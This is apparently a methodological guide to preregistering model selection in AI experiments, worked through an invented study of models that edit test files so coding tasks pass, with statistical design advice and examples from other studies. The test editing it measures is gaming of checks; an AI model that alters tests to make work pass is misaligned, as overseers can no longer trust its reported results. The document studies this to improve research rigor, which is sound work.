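Ties are the simplest case to settle in advance. "At least 5 of 20" covers a model exactly at the threshold, but "the four highest" doesn't choose between models D and E if they tie for fourth place. Xu and Chen repeatedly had to pick the best-scoring prompt from a set of candidates, and their rules broke ties in favor of the starting prompt in one procedure and the earliest candidate in another. Neither choice is obviously right, but both leave no ties to decide later. For models, a random order drawn before the first round can be used to break ties.

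How the team counts failed and refused runs can change which models it selects. Suppose provider errors end 4 of a model's 20 runs, and the model edits the tests in 4 of the other 16. That is 25% of completed runs but 20% of attempted ones, so if the threshold lies between those rates, the result depends on which number the team divides by. Repeating a run after a provider error is reasonable, because the error is not evidence about the model's behaviour. But if the team repeats refused runs until the model attempts the task, it leaves out part of that behaviour and measures the rate only among runs in which the model did not refuse. Şenol and colleagues excluded technical failures from the scores. Lencevicius repeated runs that ended in certain errors, but scored refusals as failures to complete the task.

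A limit on repeated runs protects the estimate only if the team doesn't add another run after seeing the score, because a single run can change a conclusion. Lencevicius's rules allowed one repeat after an error, and the repeat counted even if it also failed. In one game the repeat failed after earning a score of 71. After seeing this, Lencevicius raised the output limit that had caused the errors and gave the game a replacement run, which scored 18. Lencevicius was trying to explain the gap between two memory systems. Sending the model's earlier reasoning back to it accounted for 57% of the gap with the replacement run, but 35% with the repeat. A registered prediction that this share would be at least half holds only with the replacement. Lencevicius reports both results.

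Incomplete answers can make a model impossible to rank. Şenol and colleagues found that a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had been cut off mid-sentence, so its true rank could have been anywhere from sixth to fifteenth. They reported its scores but left it out of the ranking. Six other entries on their registered list of 21 had failed checks of things like the provider and the reliability of responses, and the researchers did not replace them.

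The judge, whether a person or software, will also mislabel some runs. If a judge mislabels 10% of runs in each direction, a model with a true rate of 5% will appear to have a rate of 14%. Its chance of passing "at least 5 of 20" rises from 0.3% to 14%. The errors may also favour some models. Şenol and colleagues used software to label answers as cautious or not, then had two people label a sample of 560. Compared with the human labels, the software's estimate of how often models were cautious was about 12 points higher for Claude models than for the others. The researchers devised this comparison after seeing the data, and it covers only fourteen models, but an error of that size could easily move a model across a threshold. The rule should specify which judge decides, how many runs people will check, and what happens to a model whose count changes.

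Providers may withdraw a chosen model before the second round starts. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, reserved three models for its final test and named a fourth in advance as a replacement. Naming the replacement in advance prevents the team from picking a convenient substitute later. The rule should also set a point after which the team makes no replacements, because by then it may have seen some second-round results.

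New models may appear while the experiment is running. When *Gubernaut* (2026), a study of a system for regulating agents' simulated emotions, added a fourth model family to a finished matrix, its plan allowed new rows and columns but no changes to existing cells. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further by testing only future releases. Its researchers registered their protocol in March 2026, before the models they would test existed, so they couldn't choose a model by its results. The first eligible release, Grok 4.20, provided the confirmatory result, and five later models provided exploratory ones. This approach suits a claim about future models, but the team in the invented study wants to know about models that have already edited the tests.

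### When too few models qualify

A strict rule will sometimes exclude every model, and the team will then be tempted to relax it. Four preprints from 2026 show different ways researchers have responded, but none tests whether its approach leads to better conclusions.

Lencevicius dropped one hypothesis because the model failed a registered check. The hypothesis was that a model could carry facts it had worked out into the next turn if the software sent its earlier reasoning back to it. This was testable only if the model did some reasoning when it saw the clues, so the check required reasoning in at least 10 of 20 calls. The model reasoned in none of them, and then in 6 of 20 on a harder version of the task. Lencevicius reported the hypothesis as not testable in this kind of task, rather than as wrong.

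A second attempt makes it easier to pass by luck. If the model truly reasoned in 40% of calls, it would pass one check 24% of the time and at least one of two checks 43% of the time. A rule that allows retries should therefore specify how many. Dropping a hypothesis can also make the remaining ones easier to support, because a correction for multiple tests is milder with fewer tests. Lencevicius checked that the two remaining hypotheses were still supported under the correction for all four registered ones.

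Pinto wanted to know whether changing the format instructions given to an agent would change the strength of steering it needed. Before paying for the full runs, Pinto used a free check to test whether the planned measurement could rank the different versions of the instructions. The check failed in all six combinations of model family and measurement setting, so the planning program did not launch the experiment. Pinto spent nothing on the experiment and made no causal claim, and the question remains open. Pinto attributes the failure to the older models in the study and does not assume that newer ones would fail too.

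Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, kept three models that had failed their screening. They were testing whether AI models could predict share prices from company news, with company names removed so that a model couldn't just remember what had happened to the company. Six commercial models faced four registered screens, and none passed all four. All six still identified the companies too often, and five also failed a screen for whether the prediction moved the right way when the news was changed, for example when a profit forecast was raised instead of cut. Before opening the final test data, the researchers decided to keep the three models with the best earlier scores as "screen-failing comparators", and they limited their conclusions to the particular models they tested.

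Readers can learn about the problem from the label, but the label doesn't remove it. How much the problem matters depends on the finding. The three models' predictions matched price changes between one day's close and the next morning's opening, and memory of what happened could have contributed to that. The predictions had almost no relation to price changes after the opening. Memory is a poor explanation for that failure because it would normally make predictions look better.

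In *Silent Dissent* (2026), Ni and Zou studied whether AI agents that give up a correct answer when other agents disagree still internally represent a fact behind that answer. Their selection rule chose layers (the successive stages of processing inside a model) and types of question. They wrote the first version using one model. On a larger model, it selected only layer 62 of 64, where two methods of reading the fact worked equally well, so they could not compare the methods. The same difficulty can arise when choosing models. Ni and Zou wrote a second version using the larger model's development data, before running its final test, and kept the first version on file. They also relaxed one check that the larger model would have narrowly failed, with a score of 0.28 against a minimum of 0.30, and disclosed this change.

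Ni and Zou also report the results under the old rule, so readers can see what the change did. Agents that gave in still represented the original fact under both versions, with a score of 0.22 under the new rule and 0.73 under the old one. The comparison of the two methods depended on the rule. The difference was 0.22 under the new rule, but only 0.06 under the old one, with a confidence interval that included zero. This comes partly from the new rule itself, which selects layers where one method had already done better on the development data. The researchers therefore say that their test shows only whether that advantage persists when agents give in. The new rule selected nothing for another model, so they used the old one for it. Each change may have a good reason, but together they make it more likely that every model will end up with something to test.

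It is safest to decide in advance what to do if a check fails. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) specified what would happen if each of its first three checks failed. All three failed, and the researchers followed those steps without lowering any threshold. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) skipped its planned causal stage because the results did not pass an earlier screen. Xu and Chen had set a minimum of 1,000 rows of data, and one dataset fell 23 short. They kept the minimum and used the dataset only for exploratory work. Such a small shortfall rarely makes the data useless, but making an exception for 23 missing rows would make it harder to refuse one for 50.

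The opposite problem, in which all fourteen models pass a minimum rate, is less serious. The rule would then need another step to cut the list to the number the team can test.

### A complete rule for the invented study

The rule below is for testing the claim that an intervention reduces test editing in models that come from several developers and edited the tests in at least a quarter of their first-round runs. The team would file the rule before the first round, in a place that records the date.

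1. The candidate pool is the attached list of fourteen models, with exact version names and developers. A model's developer is the organisation that released that version, even if it started from another organisation's model. Nobody adds models after the first round begins.
2. A run counts as test editing if the test file differs at all between the start and the end of the run. A script compares the two copies. Two people check five runs per model, chosen at random. If they find an error in the script, the team corrects it and recounts every run of every model.
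3. Each model gets 20 valid runs. If a provider or software error ends a run, the team repeats it, up to ten times in total for each model. Refusals and runs that reach the time limit are valid, and the team does not repeat them. A model that still lacks 20 valid runs is ineligible, and the team reports its partial results.
4. A model is eligible if it edits the tests in 5 or more of its 20 valid runs.
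5. Before the first round, a script puts all fourteen models in a random order. Its seed is the winning number in the first draw of a named public lottery after the team files the rule. This order settles every tie and every random choice, and the team never draws another.
6. From each developer, the team takes the eligible model with the highest count. If this gives more than four models, it takes the four that come first in the random order. If it gives two, three or four, it takes them all and does not fill empty places with ineligible models or second models from the same developer.
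7. If fewer than two models remain after step 6, the team cancels the confirmatory second round and publishes the first-round results. Any further experiment is exploratory. If every model is eligible, step 6 applies unchanged.
8. The first model in the random order with 0 of 20 joins as a comparison. The team reports it separately and leaves it out of the average effect. If no model has 0 of 20, there is no comparison model.
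9. If a provider withdraws or changes a chosen model before the second round begins, the team removes that model from the pool and applies steps 6 to 8 again. Once the second round has begun, there are no replacements, and the team reports any partial results.
10. Models released after the first round begins can enter only a later, exploratory extension, which leaves the original cells unchanged.

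With the counts above, models A through G are eligible. Taking the highest from each developer leaves A, C, E and G, so no draw is needed. The random order determines which of K, L, M and N is the comparison model. At 50 runs per cell, the comparison model adds 300 runs to the 1,200 for the other four.

If the provider withdrew A before the second round, B would replace it. If the provider withdrew G instead, developer S would have no eligible model left, because J edited the tests only twice. The team would then continue with A, C and E and could not add B, even though B edited the tests more often than C or E. A team that wanted to add B in such a case should have said so in step 6.

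## Recording the choice and its reasons before launch

Without a dated record, a reader of the finished paper can't tell whether the team wrote its selection rule before or after seeing the counts. How much the record can prove depends on when the team fixed the rule.

### When the team fixes the rule

If the team files its selection rule before the first round, no first-round result can have influenced the rule. Model A enters the second round because it met a standard that the team set without knowing how A would behave. The team can then also use the first round to test a prediction, for example that at least half of the models will pass.

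If the team fixes the rule after the first round but before the second, its estimates are still unbiased for the models it chose, as long as they come only from the new runs. But if the team has read that models like F and G resist such interventions, it can set the threshold just high enough to leave them out. The new runs would then correctly measure the effect, but only in models that the team already expected to respond. Fixing the rule at this stage is legitimate if the team discloses what it knew, so that readers don't mistake the chosen models for a neutral sample.

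There can be good reasons to wait before choosing models. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked AI models for figures in Norwegian law, such as tax rates and age limits, on a stated date. One question was whether models give outdated figures more often for rules that changed after a model's cutoff, the date its training data ends. Nicolaysen could not answer this from the first run. Of the five models, one had only nine questions about such rules and another had only one, against a required minimum of 30. A third gave no outdated answers to the questions used for this test, and the other two had no stated cutoff. Nicolaysen then planned a second run, committed to a criterion for choosing models, and only afterwards chose them. Eight of the eleven models chosen were included to test this question. Nicolaysen knew the first results and reused the same questions, so the choice was not blind,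 but no answer from the second run could have affected it.

A rule fixed after the second round doesn't prevent the team from choosing the models that give the most favorable result. Suppose an intervention does nothing, and the team considers two thresholds after seeing the results, one that keeps four models and a stricter one that keeps two. If the team reports whichever average shows the larger reduction, its chance of falsely reporting a significant reduction rises from 2.5% to about 4%, and more thresholds would raise it further. The result can still suggest a hypothesis, but the team needs new runs to test it.

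### Why the record must cover more than the list of models

The team makes many other choices that could change the result. Vaccaro lists 31 of them in seven groups: the models and their settings, the tools and memory they get, the prompt, the tasks and number of runs, the handling of responses, the statistical analysis, and the reporting. Several could alter the invented study even with the same models. For example, the team could allow more steps in runs with the written policy than in control runs. It could also decide, after reading the transcripts, not to count an edit to the test file if the model later restores the file.

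Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much such choices can change a result. It measured anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier, which is well established in people. The simulation combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two ways of handling outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero if there is no anchoring and positive if estimates move towards the anchor. The index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in people, but it ranged from below zero to above 1 across the specifications.

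A researcher could therefore report that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Vaccaro adds that the researcher could claim to have found the effect in three models from different families, which would look like a check on the result. But there are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, and the reader would see only one of them.

Vaccaro points out that the simulation is an illustration, and the range alone doesn't show how many specifications support each conclusion. Some of the variation may also be real. For example, a distant anchor might pull estimates more strongly than a near one, and reporting that difference would not be exploiting an arbitrary choice. Still, the simulation shows that readers need to know which specifications the researcher tried, not just the one in the paper.

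### What goes into the launch record

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template in which researchers give the exact model versions and settings, the full prompts, the outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding responses. They also confirm that data collection has not begun and disclose their pilot history: how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested during development and whether any early results shaped the hypotheses. Researchers who tried fifteen prompts before registering one have not committed misconduct, but they may have kept that prompt because it gave the pattern they expected.

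The template also has a staged option, borrowed from registered reports, which are studies whose plans a journal reviews before the researchers collect data. The researchers must register the first stage and the decision rules for the next stage before seeing the first results. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, they add 500 tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder items from a backup set.

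A selection rule works the same way. The team files the rule before the first round, then files a launch record between the rounds showing what the rule produced. The launch record below is invented, like the study it belongs to, and follows the ten-step rule given earlier.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Rule filed on 2 March, before the first round. Launch record filed on 16 March, before any second-round run. |
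| Candidate pool | Fourteen models, A to N, from seven developers. The attached file gives exact version names, settings and dates of access. |
| First-round results | 20 valid runs per model, 280 in total, from 3 to 12 March. The team repeated six runs after provider errors. All transcripts are attached. |
| Rule | The rule of 2 March, unchanged. |
| Resulting list | A, C, E and G, with L as the comparison model. |
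| Already known | In February, a team member gave model C the reporting tool in ten runs, and it edited the tests in three. The team tried four drafts of the written policy on model J, with five runs each. It has not tried any other intervention on these models. It has read one paper in which a similar tool failed on an older model from developer P. |
| Planned comparisons | Each of the five interventions against the fresh control, averaged over A, C, E and G, with Holm's correction for five tests. Results for single models are exploratory. |
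| Size | 5 models × 6 conditions × 50 runs = 1,500 runs. The team has about 80% power to detect an average fall of 15 points, even at the strictest level the correction uses. |
| Changes | The team numbers and dates every change before making any run that it affects. It gives the reason and lists the results it had seen. Where possible, it also reports what the original plan would have shown. |

The record then gives the reason for every inclusion and exclusion.

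| Model | Developer | Count out of 20 | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 17 | In | Highest eligible count from P |
| B | P | 11 | Out | Eligible, but A is higher |
| D | P | 7 | Out | Eligible, but A is higher |
| C | Q | 9 | In | Highest eligible count from Q |
| F | Q | 5 | Out | Eligible, but C is higher |
| E | R | 7 | In | Only eligible model from R |
| H | R | 4 | Out | Below 5 |
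| G | S | 5 | In | Only eligible model from S |
| J | S | 2 | Out | Below 5 |
| I | T | 3 | Out | Below 5 |
| K | T | 0 | Out | Below 5, and after L in the random order |
| L | U | 0 | Comparison | First in the random order among models with 0 |
| M | U | 0 | Out | Below 5, and after L in the random order |
| N | V | 0 | Out | Below 5, and after L in the random order |

A script could produce these reasons from the rule and the counts, but writing them out helps readers who would have chosen differently. A reader who wonders why B is missing despite having the second-highest count can see that the rule was to take one model per developer. The record also includes all the counts, so readers can apply a different rule and see which models it would have added.

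The team would probably be most tempted to leave the ten early runs on model C out of the record. The rate in those runs, three in ten, is lower than C's first-round rate of 45%, though chance could easily produce that difference. The runs are poor evidence that the tool works on C. But the team did them before writing the rule, so readers may wonder whether the team preferred a rule that was likely to include C. Disclosing the runs lets readers judge that.

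### Where to keep the record

The team can file the record in a public registry, place it in a sealed deposit, or keep it under version control.

| Place | Who sets the date | Who can read it before the results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry, such as OSF Registries | The registry | Anyone, unless the team delays publication | Competitors can read the plan, and future models may train on it |
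| Sealed deposit | The archive that receives it | Only the team | The team can seal several plans and open the one that fits |
| Version-controlled file | The team's own computer, until the team uploads the file | Only the team, or anyone if the files are public | The team can change dates and history before it uploads the file |

For most teams a public registry is the best choice, because readers can find the plan even if the team never publishes any results. A sealed deposit suits studies whose prompts must stay secret. The team can deposit the whole file with access restricted, or publish only its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. Because a team could seal several plans and later reveal only the one that suits its results, it should keep one public, numbered list of everything it has sealed.

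A version-controlled file is the most convenient of the three and shows exactly what changed between versions. But Git, the most widely used version-control system, takes the date of each change from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. A cryptographic signature identifies who approved the file but doesn't prove when they approved it. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* reports a signed preregistration recorded at least 24 hours before the main run, and acknowledges that readers can't verify the signature from the released files alone. A team can keep its working record under version control and deposit a public copy at each stage to get the benefits of both.

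Nicolaysen's two runs differ in when the list of models was made public. Before the first run, Nicolaysen published the preregistration on Zenodo, a public archive, but saved the list only in a local version-controlled file, ten seconds before the first logged attempt. The plan required the list to be published before any result. Nicolaysen published it the next day, after analysing the results privately but before making them public, and by then had changed two of its five entries. The paper lists this as a deviation. For the second run, Nicolaysen published the preregistration, including the list of models, at 13:53:28 on 17 October 2026, 79 seconds before the pilot began. But the paper does not quote the criterion for choosing the models, so a reader who wants to check the choice has to look for it in the deposited files.

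A gap of 79 seconds is enough to establish the order of events if nobody has falsified the logs. An archive's date proves that the plan existed by then, but no archive can show that the team hadn't already made the same runs in private.

A stated intention to register a plan is weaker evidence than a dated registration. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested how well AI models recommend rented homes in New York. According to its status note, the version of 23 August was "written to be lodged as a pre-registration" before data collection, and the version with results followed two weeks later. The note does not include a registry, a filing date or an identifier. Lo describes 48 comparisons between groups of users as pre-specified, along with a margin of $50 a month for treating two results as equivalent. Readers have to take this on trust without a dated copy held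 by someone else. Lo also lists the parts of the plan that were not carried out, including a baseline without a language model and a small test of consumer products, so readers can see that the finished study was narrower than the plan.

### Objections to preregistration

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They argue that high costs discourage researchers from trying many specifications in traditional experiments. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because nothing else discourages researchers from doing this. Systematic reviews are a precedent, since registries for them now have wide support even though reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing.

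Low cost makes it easier for other researchers to repeat an experiment and expose a lucky result. Lo's 9,945 attempted calls cost about $57. But repeating an experiment won't expose a favourable choice of models. If the team kept only models that truly respond to the reporting tool, anyone who repeated the experiment on those models would find the same effect. Similarly, Vaccaro points out that publishing code lets others reproduce the reported specification but doesn't reveal the ones the researchers tried and abandoned.

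Another objection is that researchers can explore first and register later, presenting the specification that worked as if they had planned it. Vaccaro's answer is the pilot history, where such researchers must either disclose their exploration or lie in a permanent record. This deters some people, but it relies on honesty. The damage depends on what the team does after registering. If it secretly tries the interventions on all fourteen models, registers the four best and then makes entirely new runs, its estimates for those four are unbiased, but it has misled readers about how it chose them and therefore about how widely the effect applies. If it secretly runs the whole second round five times and reports the best attempt, the estimate itself is biased, and a useless intervention has about a 12% chance of showing a significant reduction in at least one attempt.

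Some researchers also fear that registration stifles discovery. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore as long as they label the results as exploratory, and that a surprising result becomes more credible if a later registered study confirms it. The most striking result in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* was unplanned. The researchers gave two models written personas and asked them to program. One persona, a research librarian, was meant only as a control. With that persona, Claude Opus said it was not a programmer, or something similar, in 55 of 60 responses, and 12 of the 60 contained no code. GPT-5.5 always wrote code and never made such a statement. The preregistration did not include a plan to count these responses, so the researchers reported the finding as exploratory and recommended a registered replication.

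Vaccaro accepts that registration takes effort and may commit researchers to an analysis they later regret. It is not yet known whether registration makes AI experiments more reliable. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies in psychology report smaller effects and more null results, as would be expected if registration reduced selective reporting. But researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

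A registered plan can also help a researcher resist an attractive result. In Nicolaysen's second run, models gave outdated answers more often for rules that changed after their cutoff, by 17.8 percentage points, and the main test was highly significant. But those rules had more old values on average, so a guess was more likely to match one of them. The plan included a check for this possible flaw, which counted only the most recent differing value. On that check, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, with a confidence interval from −3.6 to 12.7. All the other registered checks supported the original finding, but Nicolaysen concluded that the support was not robust, because only this check dealt with the flaw. Without a registered plan, a less careful researcher could have left this check out without anyone noticing.

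### When the models change after launch

The list of models in an experiment often changes from the original plan, which can greatly affect the conclusions. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports four preregistered studies of groups of AI agents, some of which had instructions meant to make them behave more safely. In English, the instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in all three model families tested. In Japanese, they could increase it, depending on the model. Replacing one of those models might therefore change the conclusion about Japanese but not the one about English.

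An earlier version of the experiment in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* ran six models instead of the two in its locked design. Its preregistration was unsigned and still contained placeholders. Six models make fifteen possible pairs, so a team in that position could report whichever pair gave the clearest result. For the final experiment, the researchers added the locked list of models described earlier and a check that blocked the main run until the preregistration had no placeholders, its hashes matched the files in use, and at least a day had passed since the lead researcher signed it.

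According to the log, the AI agent running the experiment made no calls to the tested models before the signature, and it stopped again when the temperature, a setting that controls how random the models' answers are, didn't match the signed document. The models had rejected the planned value, so the researchers signed an amendment before the main run. A lock like this works well against accidental changes but less well against a team that wants to cheat, because the team controls both the lock and the log.

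Adding models can be legitimate if the team keeps the original results separate. *Gubernaut* compared AI agents with and without a system meant to keep them calm under provocation. Three models each produced answers and judged all three models' answers, giving nine combinations of answering model and judge. The researcher locked the plan on 10 June 2026 and saw the results the next day. The agents with the system were calmer in eight combinations, but the plan had required all nine. On 20 June the researcher registered an extension with Grok 4.3, chosen because it came from a developer outside the original three and might judge differently. The researcher had recorded hashes of the earlier answers, so any change to them would have been detectable.

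All seven new combinations favoured the system, raising the total from eight out of nine to fifteen out of sixteen. *Gubernaut* still reports the original failure, but the researcher was evaluating their own system and chose to extend the matrix after seeing the first results. In three of the new combinations, Grok judged the same answers as before, so only the four with answers written by Grok tested the system on new output. Readers can separate these four from the rest because of the dates and the freeze.

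Nicolaysen's log of 30 deviations and amendments includes several changes to the models, made for different reasons. In the second run, Nicolaysen dropped two Gemini models because Google no longer offered them to new users, and a third because the free quota was too small. None of these reasons depended on how the models answered the questions, but the losses left only five models to test the question about cutoffs, all from Anthropic or Google's Gemma family.

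Nicolaysen made some changes in the first run after seeing answers, so these need closer attention. One was to stop a run of NB-Llama 8B, a Norwegian model, after finding that 48 of 99 answers had reached the length limit, and replace it with a version that used the chat format recommended by the model's developers. Nicolaysen published the counts from the abandoned run, so readers can check whether the switch discarded a bad result. The model did poorly both times, with 6 of 109 answers correct (5.5%) in the abandoned run and 8.5% correct in the replacement on the 880 questions in the main analysis. Nicolaysen also decided at first to exclude another model, NorMistral 7B, from all comparisons because the scoring software couldn't interpret any of its 20 pilot answers. Nicolaysen later reversed that decision and reported the model like the others, although 99.8% of its answers in the main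 analysis were uninterpretable.

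## Designing the second round so the selection cannot leak into the result

The launch record fixes the models and the planned comparisons. But the luck that got a model chosen can still affect the result if the team compares new intervention runs with old control runs, or if it tests every intervention on the task that led it to choose the model.

### A fresh control

In the earlier example, a useless intervention seemed to cut the rate from 22% to 10% because the team used the first round as its baseline. If the team compares 50 intervention runs with that baseline, the useless intervention will appear to lower a model's rate about 98% of the time. If it compares them with 50 fresh control runs instead, both rates will average 10%. The intervention will look better than the control about 43% of the time, worse equally often, and the same the rest of the time.

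The team must do the control runs and the intervention runs at the same time. Suppose the provider changes a model halfway through the second round, and its rate of test editing falls from 40% to 30%. If the team did all the control runs first, a useless intervention would seem to prevent 10 cases per 100 runs. If a script launched all the runs in random order, both rates would average about 35%. *Optimal design for multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* (Wason and Jaki, 2011) similarly recommends testing several treatments side by side against one control group because this removes many outside influences.

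The control also needs the same settings, including the step limit, temperature and scoring method. But the same setting can affect the groups being compared differently. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six models give doctors medical information that they withhold from patients. Every answer had a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5.2 returned no text in 73 of 220 answers to doctors and in none of 220 to patients, and nearly all the empty answers had used up the limit. On a scale of harmful omissions from 0 to 4, GPT-5.2 scored 0.52 points worse with doctors when empty answers counted as complete failures, but 0.41 points worse with patients when Gringras excluded them.

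The written policy could cause a similar problem in the invented study. A model that uses many steps to read the policy may run out before it reaches the test file, so the policy would seem to prevent test editing. The team should set the step limit high enough that few runs reach it, and report how many runs reached it in each column.

### Dividing the runs

All five interventions share one control, whereas separate experiments would each need their own. An extra control run makes all five comparisons more precise, while an extra intervention run improves only that intervention's comparison, so the control should get more runs than any single intervention.

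Suppose the control has *m* runs, each of *k* interventions has *n* runs, and the outcome of a single run has the same variance σ² everywhere. Each estimated effect then has variance σ²(1/*m* + 1/*n*). One more control run lowers each of the *k* variances by about σ²/*m*², and one more intervention run lowers one variance by about σ²/*n*². The best division makes the two gains equal:

k/m² = 1/n², so m = n√k

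With five interventions, the control should get √5 (about 2.2) times as many runs as each intervention. *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* credits this rule to the statistician Dunnett, and *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) frames the same problem as minimising the total variance of the comparisons. The table applies the rule to 300 runs of one model, assuming an intervention cuts the rate from 40% to 20%.

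| Control runs | Runs per intervention | Standard error of the effect | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 8.9 points | 61% |
| 100 | 40 | 8.0 points | 71% |
| 150 | 30 | 8.3 points | 67% |
| 200 | 20 | 9.6 points | 55% |

The team doesn't have to match this ratio exactly, since 150 control runs work almost as well as 100. But with 200, each intervention gets so few runs that the team is less likely to detect the effect than with equal cells. Giving the control more runs also makes the five results less dependent on one another. An unusually high control rate makes every intervention look good at once, and with equal cells the correlation between any two estimated effects is about 0.5. With 100 control runs and 40 per intervention, it falls to about 0.3.

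The rule suits a team that compares interventions only with the control. If the team also wants to know whether the policy and the tool together work better than the policy alone, the rule raises the standard error of that comparison by about 12%. *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* adds that other rules may do better when treatments join or leave partway through.

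A team can skip new control runs only if earlier data are a fair guide to the control rate. In an example from *Bayesian sample sizes for exploratory clinical trials comparing multiple experimental treatments* (2014), researchers already know so much about the control that the best design gives 68 patients to each of two new treatments and none to the control. The first-round runs of the chosen models are not a fair guide, because the team chose those models for their high rates, so the second round needs its own control runs.

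### New tasks

In the first round, each model tried to repair the same program 20 times. Model A edited the tests in 17 of its runs, perhaps because of something about that program, such as an error message that names the test file. If so, new control runs on the same program would also show a high rate. The estimated effect would be correct for that program but might not hold for others.

Because each model's rate varies from program to program, the team can choose the wrong models even with unlimited runs on one program. Suppose all fourteen models edit the tests in 25% of runs on average across many programs, but each model's rate varies between programs with a standard deviation of 15 points. The four models with the highest true rates on any one program would average about 42% on that program, but 25% on new ones.

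Running a model many times on one program gives a precise estimate of its behavior there, but little information about its behavior on other programs. Suppose a model's rate averages 40% across programs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows how well 50 runs estimate that average.

| Programs | Runs on each | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 21 points |
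| 5 | 10 | 11 points |
| 10 | 5 | 9 points |
| 50 | 1 | 7 points |

With one program, even 5,000 runs would leave a standard error of 20 points. Using the same programs in every column removes much of this variation from the estimated effect, because a program that leads to test editing does so in the control too. But the effect itself may vary between programs. If the reporting tool prevents 35 cases per 100 runs on half of all programs and 5 on the other half, a team with one program will measure either 35 or 5, not the average of 20.

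The analysis has to treat programs, not runs, as the independent observations, and a study by Gringras shows how much this can matter. For each medical scenario, Gringras listed the actions that a good answer should include and marked those likely to conflict with a model's safety training, such as giving a schedule for coming off a sedative. Models included the marked actions 13.1 percentage points more often when answering doctors than when answering patients, but the other actions only 1.7 points more often. The study graded 2,484 actions, but they came from only eight pairs of scenarios, which five models answered five times each. The difference between the two gaps has a p-value of 0.0008 if each combination of model and scenario pair counts as one observation, and 0.07 if each scenario pair does. The evidence that the pattern would appear in new scenarios is therefore much weaker than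 one would expect from 2,484 grades.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used separate prompts for selection and testing. The study used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models studied tend to prefer "John". To find which attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) cause this error, the researchers first used one set of prompts to identify heads whose removal seemed to help. This left 21 of 144 heads in one model. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts, then froze the list and tested it on names and sentence templates they had not used to choose the heads.

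Neutralising the chosen heads moved all four tested models towards the right name. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name to gain on an unrelated third name, only two of the four clearly improved. To calculate the uncertainty, Dahiya and Blondin resampled whole templates before individual sentences, so that they did not count many sentences from one template as independent evidence. They selected parts of a model, but the same separation of selection from testing works for choosing whole models.

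In the invented study, the team could write ten new programs with the same kind of mistake in their test files. On each program, each chosen model would get ten control runs and four runs of each intervention, which gives the table's 100 control runs and 40 runs per intervention. To avoid favouring an intervention, the team should write all ten programs before it sees any second-round results and use every program.

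The team could also run the control 20 more times per model on the original program. If model A edited the tests often on that program but rarely on the new ones, the team would know that its selection had depended on the program. The team would leave these runs out of the main estimate.

### Keeping pilot runs out of the main analysis

A team that has made fresh runs on new tasks may still be tempted to add old runs to the analysis, especially if scoring is expensive. Gringras registered a plan that excluded pilot data from the main analyses, but 540 of the 785 answers that received the main, more detailed scoring came from a pilot. The other 245 came from the main run, which had produced 3,600 answers. The paper reports this as a deviation from the plan.

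Gringras kept only scenarios that made at least four models cautious in pilot runs, so the models' pilot behaviour influenced which scenarios the benchmark contained. The results don't suggest that the pilot answers inflated the main finding. Across five models, the average gap between patients and doctors was 0.365 points in the eight scenario pairs scored from the pilot and 0.386 in the fourteen scored from the main run. But all the scenarios had passed the same filter, so this comparison can't show how large the gap would be in scenarios chosen without it.

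The analysis of individual actions is less secure because all 2,484 grades come from the pilot, with no main-run grades for comparison. Separating pilot and main-run data in every table would make clear which findings the main run supports.

### Models that the rule left out

Fresh runs on new tasks give a sound estimate for A, C, E and G, but can't show whether the effect is limited to models like them. To find out, the team has to try at least one intervention on models it did not choose. The comparison model L is little use for this because its rate is probably too low to show a reduction.

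Six other models left out by the rule, B, D, F, H, I and J, each edited the tests in 2 to 11 of 20 runs. The team could test them without the full matrix by choosing one intervention in advance, such as the reporting tool, and giving each model 20 control runs and 20 runs with the tool, spread over the new programs. That takes 240 runs, a fifth of the 1,200 for the four chosen models. If the six models' rates average 27%, as in the first round, the standard error of their average effect is about 5 points. If the tool also works about equally well on all the programs, the team would have about a 75% chance of detecting a halving of the rate.

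The team should compare the proportion of cases prevented as well as the difference in percentage points, because a tool that halves every model's rate lowers it by more points in models that started with a high rate.

A non-significant difference between the groups is weak evidence that the effect is the same. Suppose the team adds one unselected model, with 100 control runs and 40 runs with the tool. The standard error of the difference between the tool's effect on that model and its average effect on the four chosen models is then about 9 points. The true difference would have to be about 25 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the team would learn little from adding only one model unless the effect there is very different.

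### Updates by the provider

The fresh control also protects the estimate if a provider updates a model between rounds, because the control and the interventions all use the new version. But the estimate then describes the new version, which may no longer meet the rule used to select the old one.

The best protection against a model changing between rounds is to use models with public weights and keep a copy of the weights. For commercial models, the team can request a dated version instead of a general name, which the provider may later point to a different model, and save any version information returned with each answer.

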